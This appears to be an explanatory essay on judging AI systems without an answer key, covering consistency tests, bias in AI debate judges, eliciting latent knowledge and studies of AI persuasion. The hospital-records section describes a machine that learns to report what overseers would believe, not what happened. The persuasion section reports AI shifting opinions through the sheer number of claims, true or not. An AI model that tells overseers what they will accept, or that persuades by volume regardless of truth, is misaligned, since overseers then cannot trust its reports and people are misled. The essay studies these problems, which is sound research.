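Settling is good evidence if something limits how much can still change. After ten terms of the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., the remaining terms can add at most 1/1,024. Nobody has a limit like this for moral reflection, where a single new argument might overturn a thousand earlier verdicts. Even in logical induction, where prices always converge, there is no general way to calculate when they will be close to their final values.

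### Asking the same question in another way

A designer can find some errors in a model without knowing the right answers by checking whether it gives equivalent answers to equivalent questions. Suppose the model gives a 70% chance that the deliberators would prefer budget A to budget B. When the designer lists the budgets in the opposite order, the model gives a 60% chance that they would prefer B. If they must prefer one or the other, the two chances should add up to 100%. They add up to 130%, so at least one of them is 15 or more percentage points away from what the evidence supports.

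The same reasoning works for plain verdicts. If reversing the order changes a judge's choice on 20 of 100 questions, one of the two verdicts on each of those 20 questions is wrong, so at least 20 of the 200 verdicts, or 10%, are wrong.

Language models do fail this test. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that their judges often favoured an answer because of its position, and more so in debates than under other methods. To reduce this effect, Khan and colleagues had language models judge every debate twice, swapping the order of the debaters the second time.

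People's verdicts can also change when only the presentation changes. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to identify the culprit in detective stories after reading a debate between two language models. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, a logical fallacy or extra length. With the facts of the story unchanged, the trick moved verdicts towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The researchers used only tricks that had already changed the verdict of at least one language model, so typical rhetoric may have a smaller effect. They also had too few judges to establish the effect of any single trick.

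A more demanding test uses questions that are related but not equivalent. Someone who learns that supersonic airliners once flew passengers should also revise her answers to other questions about them. Carro and colleagues asked some of their judges about a different part of the topic after the debate. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe the benefit as carrying over, but the rise was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the judges understood the topic better or had only learned which answer to give.

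Consistency tests can put a lower bound on a proxy's error, but not an upper bound. A model that always prefers the cheaper budget is perfectly consistent. Reversing all of a good model's preferences would leave it exactly as consistent as before. A machine trained to pass the tests may learn to make the same mistake every time.

When people give inconsistent answers, they may have no settled view, as in the survey about communist journalists. If so, a designer who forces the answers into agreement is choosing for them.

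### A machine that reports what people would believe

A machine can pass many of these tests by learning to predict people's opinions. Suppose a hospital's machine forecasts the effects of a plan in great detail, and people ask it whether patients will wait less. They train it on past plans, marking its answers against the hospital's records, which the manager of one ward has altered.

| | What the records show | What happened | A truthful answer | What people would believe |
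|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward 1 | Shorter waits | Shorter waits | Shorter | Shorter |
| Ward 2 | Longer waits | Longer waits | Longer | Longer |
| Ward 3 | Shorter waits | Longer waits | Longer | Shorter |

A machine could learn to answer truthfully or to say what people would believe after reading the records. Both machines give the same answer for every ward whose records are accurate. They differ only on ward 3, where people would mark the truthful answer as wrong. If one ward in a hundred has altered records, the truthful machine scores 99% and the one that predicts people's beliefs scores 100%, so training favours the second.

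This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which the Alignment Research Center posed in the same 2021 report as its definition of utility. The machine may encode the fact that patients in ward 3 are waiting longer, since its forecast depends on that fact, but people have no obvious way to reward the machine for reporting it. The Center used the term "human simulator" for a machine that answers as a person would, and wanted a training method that would avoid producing one even in the worst case.

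Better checks reduce the problem but don't remove it. If the hospital also interviews patients, people will discover what happened in ward 3. But the machine can then learn to predict what people would believe after reading the records and the interviews, so the problem returns wherever both are misleading. The designer could alter some records herself and see whether the machine reports the changes. This is a good test with a hidden answer, but a machine might pass it by predicting what the designer knows, and still give a false answer about changes nobody knows about.

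The experiments by Burns and colleagues give some reason for hope, because the student models often gave better answers than the weaker models that supervised them. However, Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably have a clear representation of how people think, whereas the student models may not have had one of how a much weaker model makes mistakes. Future models might therefore be more likely to copy their supervisors than these students were. The student models were also trained on a great deal of text by capable humans, which, they point out, may have made the models' knowledge artificially easy to elicit.

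A solution would only partly help with an unactionable definition. A truthful machine could tell Rosa that the records were false, or that it predicted the deliberators would choose budget A and why. It could not tell her their actual verdict, because it could not compute that either. She would have an honest estimate but would still need a way to check how accurate the machine's estimates were.

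### How far people's verdicts can serve as the reference

When no answer key exists, designers often treat people's considered verdicts as the standard. This works only if the verdicts don't depend too much on the machine being tested. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint, June 2026, since revised) gives reason to doubt that the verdicts will stay independent. The study covers 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people, in which either an AI system or a human tried to change someone's mind.

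The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale, they moved people's opinions on British political issues 8.3 points more than a conversation on a neutral topic did. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than that. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers.

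The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. They wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

How much people's opinions moved depended on the number of claims they heard and hardly at all on whether those claims were true. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with how much people felt their partner had lied or made things up (0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. If Rosa gives her verdict after a long conversation with the machine, a high score may mostly reflect how many claims the machine made.

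These results don't show that AI moved people away from the truth. The issues were political and had no answer key, and some of the AI systems were more accurate than the human persuaders. Each person also heard only one side, as in consultancy. In a debate, an equally persuasive opponent might cancel the effect. Results from Khan, Rahman and Carro and their colleagues suggest that an opponent does help, but Liu and colleagues found that rhetoric still mattered with one.

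AI's influence fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. A designer who collects verdicts right after the conversation would therefore record opinions that most people don't keep. The later opinions aren't necessarily better, since people may have forgotten good arguments along with bad ones.

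People resist false arguments better when they already know the answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models argued for true and false answers to factual questions. True and false arguments were equally persuasive when people had little confidence in their own answer, but false arguments were relatively less persuasive when people were already confident of the truth. However, people gave only 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

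Designers can make verdicts more trustworthy by recording them both before people talk to the machine and months afterwards, giving both sides of an argument the same short space, and asking about things people can check for themselves. Rosa's opinion on whether a clinic closed without warning would then be a good standard for judging the machine, but her opinion on whether the deliberators would put patients' freedom before their health would be a much weaker standard, because she has little reason to be confident about it before the machine starts to argue.
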